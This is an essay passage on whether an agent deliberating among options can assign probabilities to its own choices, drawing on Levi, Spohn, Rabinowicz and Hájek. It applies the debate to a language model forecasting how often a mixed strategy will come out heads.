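Some philosophers, mainly Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, have a more basic objection to self-prediction. They hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own options while deciding among them, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a betting argument to conclude that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their options while they are choosing. Suppose an agent can choose *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. Someone offers a bet that pays 100 if the agent chooses *a*. The agent can take the bet and then choose *a*, so any price up to 100 is acceptable. If probabilities are the same as fair betting rates, the agent must be certain of choosing *a*. Levi also holds that an option is not really open to an agent who is certain not to take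 it. That leaves only *a*, so the principles of rational choice have no bad option to rule out. Levi rejects such probabilities to avoid this result, and considers them useless for deliberation but not contradictory in themselves.

In a 1977 paper, Spohn argued that the odds don't determine whether someone will bet on their own action. Rabinowicz illustrates this in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* with two bets at the same odds. One costs 10 and pays 15, for a profit of 5, and the other costs 4 and pays 6, for a profit of 2. If it takes a profit of more than 4 to make the action worth doing, the agent should accept only the first. Spohn also had a simpler argument, that people choose the action they like best however probable it is.

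Rabinowicz replies that these arguments show a weakness in bets as a measure of probability. If the offer of a bet changes what someone is likely to do, it can't measure how likely they were to do it before. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) gives the example of someone confident of falling asleep tonight. A bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep might well keep that person awake, but this doesn't mean there was no probability of sleep beforehand.

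Rabinowicz objects to Levi that being willing to take the bet *and* choose *a* differs from being willing to take the bet alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi answers that the agent is choosing the whole combination, and that an agent who chooses something must fully believe the choice will take effect.

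Rabinowicz and Hájek also think the probabilities could help an agent spend less time on options it is unlikely to choose. The probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller believes that Death has predicted which of two cities they will visit and is waiting there. Leaning toward one city makes the other look safer, so the traveller changes plans, and then the first city looks safer. The self-correcting coin goes through the same cycle when its forecast alternates between 50% and 85%. Hájek describes theories in which an agent keeps revising such probabilities until they reach an equilibrium, where more than one option can have a positive probability.

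The replies are stronger than the original arguments, which depend heavily on equating probabilities with betting rates. But the dispute matters less for self-forecasts than it seems, because Levi assumes that agents carry out what they choose.

### Predicting how a settled plan will turn out

Suppose an agent has already settled on a mixed strategy of 50% heads and wants to know how often it will say heads. It is no longer choosing between heads and tails, and it doesn't fully control which one comes out. Levi accepts that an agent may assign probabilities to its own behaviour when it isn't deliberating about that behaviour or lacks control over it. Even the strict form of the thesis therefore allows the agent to forecast that it will say heads 85% of the time.

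The agent may also want to use its forecast to choose a better plan. Its options are then the probabilities it could aim for, and the frequency of heads is a consequence of the option it picks. Levi allows agents to use the probabilities of consequences given each option, which the execution map provides. For instance, an agent can judge that aiming for 50% would produce 85% heads and aiming for 20% would produce 50% heads, without predicting which aim it will choose.

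Forecasting the overall probability of heads is more troublesome while the agent is still choosing its aim. Rabinowicz points out that if agents can't assign probabilities to their options, they can't assign them to any event that depends on those options either. On Levi's view, the agent could not state a single probability for heads until it had chosen an aim. Rabinowicz and Hájek would let it state one earlier.

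Hájek's example of choosing wine is close to this case. A diner who likes red and white equally and lets a fair coin decide should assign each a probability of one half. If the diner knew that the coin landed on red 85% of the time, they should assign red 85%, whatever split they had wanted. Similarly, in some game theory models, players sometimes make a move they didn't intend because their hands "tremble", and each player takes their own trembles into account.

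The plan and the forecast can differ because they are based on different things. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that a decision, like a prediction, gives a person a view of the future, but that this view is based on reasons for acting rather than evidence of what is likely. For example, a prompt that asks for a fair coin gives a model a reason to aim for 50%, even when its record of past flips is evidence for 85%.

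An agent can change its aim in response to that evidence and still keep the same target. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends using self-prediction to decide what to do, but adds that the standards for an ideal agent still apply to some extent to an imperfect one. Similarly, an agent that aims for 20% because it expects to overshoot is still trying to reach 50%, and its success is still measured by how close it gets to 50%.

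Language models don't always stick to a plan. In Foster's transcripts, Gemma 4 went back to deliberating when it should have been carrying out its mixture. A separate call can still forecast the result, since Levi allows that agents can predict their own later choices as they would predict someone else's. But if the model forecasts its final answer in the same call that gives the answer, it can react to the forecast by changing its aim, and the fixed-point problem returns. The model can avoid this by forecasting what each aim would produce, choosing one aim on that basis and then keeping to it.
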